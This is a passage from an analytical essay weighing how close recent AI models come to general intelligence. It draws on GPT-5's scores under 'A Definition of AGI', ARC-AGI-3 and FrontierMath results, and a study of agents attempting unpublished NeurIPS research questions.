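The framework can't yet show whether any real model is like this, because the profiles Burnell and colleagues present are of hypothetical systems. They say that tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps. They also recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that this causes difficulties. For example, if a model can search the Internet during a test of its historical knowledge, the test measures only how well it searches.

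### GPT-5's score on "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides scores that can be used to estimate how close fixing the three faults would bring a model to general intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and gives each of the remaining ten abilities 10 points.

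OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. It got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucination, which are part of the 10 for long-term memory retrieval, and none of the 10 points for long-term memory storage. Full marks for avoiding hallucination would raise its total to 61, and full marks for both would raise it to 71.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-5 | After both repairs | Still missing |
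|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling to comprehension and composition | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, other people's beliefs | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Holding text, sounds and images in mind | 4 | 4 | 6 |
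| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it learns from recent experience | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas fluently and without hallucination | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **57** | **71** | **29** |

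Someone who thinks models lack only truthfulness, persistence and reliability could fairly object that this calculation leaves out reliability. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into narrower ones, and GPT-5 often earned only some of the points for a narrower ability. If inconsistency caused all these partial scores, perfect reliability would add another 13 points and bring the total to 84.

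That is probably too generous. GPT-5 earned one point out of four for visual working memory, which covers remembering pictures, transforming them, keeping track of a location and answering questions about long videos. A model that could do only one of these would also get one point, but its problem would be a lack of range. However, GPT-5 may occasionally succeed in some areas where it scored zero, so 84 isn't a strict upper limit either.

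Of the 16 points that would still be missing, 7 are for speed, including reaction time and moving a pointer, and 8 are for tasks that involve sight or hearing. The remaining point is for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. Someone who agrees with Philosophy Bear that a definition of AGI shouldn't exclude Helen Keller will give little weight to the points for sight and hearing. Speed also seems less important than the ability to do the task at all. Astra's success at games whose rules nobody explains suggests that newer models have at least some ability to adapt. On the most generous reading, the claim is fairly close to true for tasks that involve only text, but it is false for the full list.

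The claim fits GPT-4 less well. GPT-4 scored 27 on the same list, and GPT-5 scored 30 points higher without improving on hallucination or long-term storage. GPT-4 also lacked much of the list's mathematics, reasoning, vision and hearing, so by this measure it was wrong to say in 2023 that it lacked only truthfulness and a better memory.

### What the score depends on

The figure of 71 depends on giving every ability the same weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for long-term storage would still get 9 points for speed, and asks whether a system that retains nothing new can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues share this concern. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and recommend reporting the whole profile because the total can mislead.

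*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic average. A geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalizes low scores much more. GPT-5's geometric average is 0 because its long-term memory score is 0. Fixing its hallucinations alone would leave the average at 0, fixing its long-term memory alone would raise it to 61, and fixing both would raise it to 65. Whether memory looks like one fault among many or the main obstacle to AGI therefore depends largely on how one combines the scores.

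Hendrycks and colleagues apply the term "capability contortions" to cases where one strength covers for a weakness elsewhere. For example, a developer can put a whole project into a model's working memory because the model can't store it, or connect the model to a search engine because it recalls facts unreliably. They argue that the first method becomes too inefficient when a task involves weeks of accumulated information, and that the second doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience. So a harness that improves a model's results might add few points to its score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition excludes autonomy but doesn't state whether a model that performs only when prompted can qualify.

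The scores are also old. Hendrycks and colleagues' table ends with GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on that table. Astra hallucinates less than its predecessor and can handle games with unstated rules, so its profile probably differs from GPT-5's. But those results come from different tests, so converting them into points would be a guess.

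### Why solving every puzzle game would not prove AGI

In a 2025 comment that Marcus quotes, Ben Goertzel said that the people who popularised the term AGI meant both a human breadth of knowledge and capability and "a human-like ability to generalize from experience to very different situations". He said he had seen no system built around a language model that came close to that ability. ARC-AGI-3 is one of the best tests of it so far, and Astra almost completely solved the test when its harness preserved its reasoning between moves.

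In a post quoted by Live Science, Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, repeated the Foundation's position that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", though he considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, the Foundation's reason is that the games are closed worlds with fixed mechanisms and definite goals, and don't reproduce the complexity of the real world. Unlike a person setting up a business, a player can be sure that a level has a solution, that the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and that nobody will change the goal halfway through.

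The games test a limited range of tasks, so Astra's score on them doesn't show whether it would fail at open-ended ones, which need separate tests. Its results on office work are much less impressive. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Live Science, Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business tasks that involve several steps and applications. This average doesn't show whether the problem is the range of tasks Astra can do or how reliably it does them.

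Analysts have reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Diario TI reports that Forrester, a research firm, classifies Astra as an early form of "competent AGI" because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Forrester concedes that Astra retains what it learns for only one session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. The AGI Society considers the published evidence insufficient. Its review sensibly distinguishes abilities that Astra has failed to show from those that nobody has tested in a comparable way.

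### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test of novelty because some of its problems have no known solution that a model could remember. Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems whose answers the examiners already know. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, also has a set of 68 unsolved problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two of them within the fixed budget.

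The contrast suggests that Astra is far better at reaching answers somebody already has than at finding new ones. But mathematicians had not solved any of the 68 open problems, so solving 2 may be a remarkable result, and it certainly doesn't put Astra below the human level. The other 66 failures seem to reflect limited range, at least within that budget. They could instead reflect low reliability if Astra has a small chance of solving many of those problems, and only repeated attempts at them could settle that.

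In October 2026 OpenAI announced 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and published them with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to TNW, OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

A Lean proof removes almost all doubt about a result's reliability. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but they don't need to trust the model's reasoning. Reliability remains the main doubt about the other manuscripts until specialists have read them. If most of the results are correct, they will be strong evidence that the model's range includes new mathematics. They will be weaker evidence of judgement, because a correct theorem, even one verified in Lean, can be trivial or of no interest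 to anyone.

### Two unpublished research questions

Judgement is easier to examine in research that has no automatic check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect changes in the character of the data that a certain kind of model receives. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with processors for experiments, full web access and $3,000 for calls to the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

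They rejected both papers. The paper on personas got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering with only logistical help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven researchers who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

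The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that the other agent had concluded that no useful signals existed after trying a few that failed.

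Each agent could also send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, much as Mollick's model had answered every criticism of its research paper with another analysis. The agents gave serious and minor objections about the same weight.

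Untruthfulness doesn't explain this. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them. Some of the failures do suggest unreliability or a lack of persistence. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit despite explicit instructions, which was unreliable. Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unused, which looks like a lack of persistence. But the six days already included a one-day extension. The agent working on personas used it for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed, and the other kept revising a paper that its own reviewer still rejected.

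The main shortfall was therefore in judging which criticisms were fatal and when to start again. The study's co-authors disagree over whether to call this poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early idea. It seems to be a consistent weakness rather than bad luck, since the same failures appeared in all five runs, including pilots and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness.

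The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Both models are older than Astra. Most people couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper either, so the rejections alone don't show that the agents lack general intelligence. The original authors had worked on their questions for months. Giving a few doctoral students the same questions, money and six days would show how much of the failure was due to the deadline.
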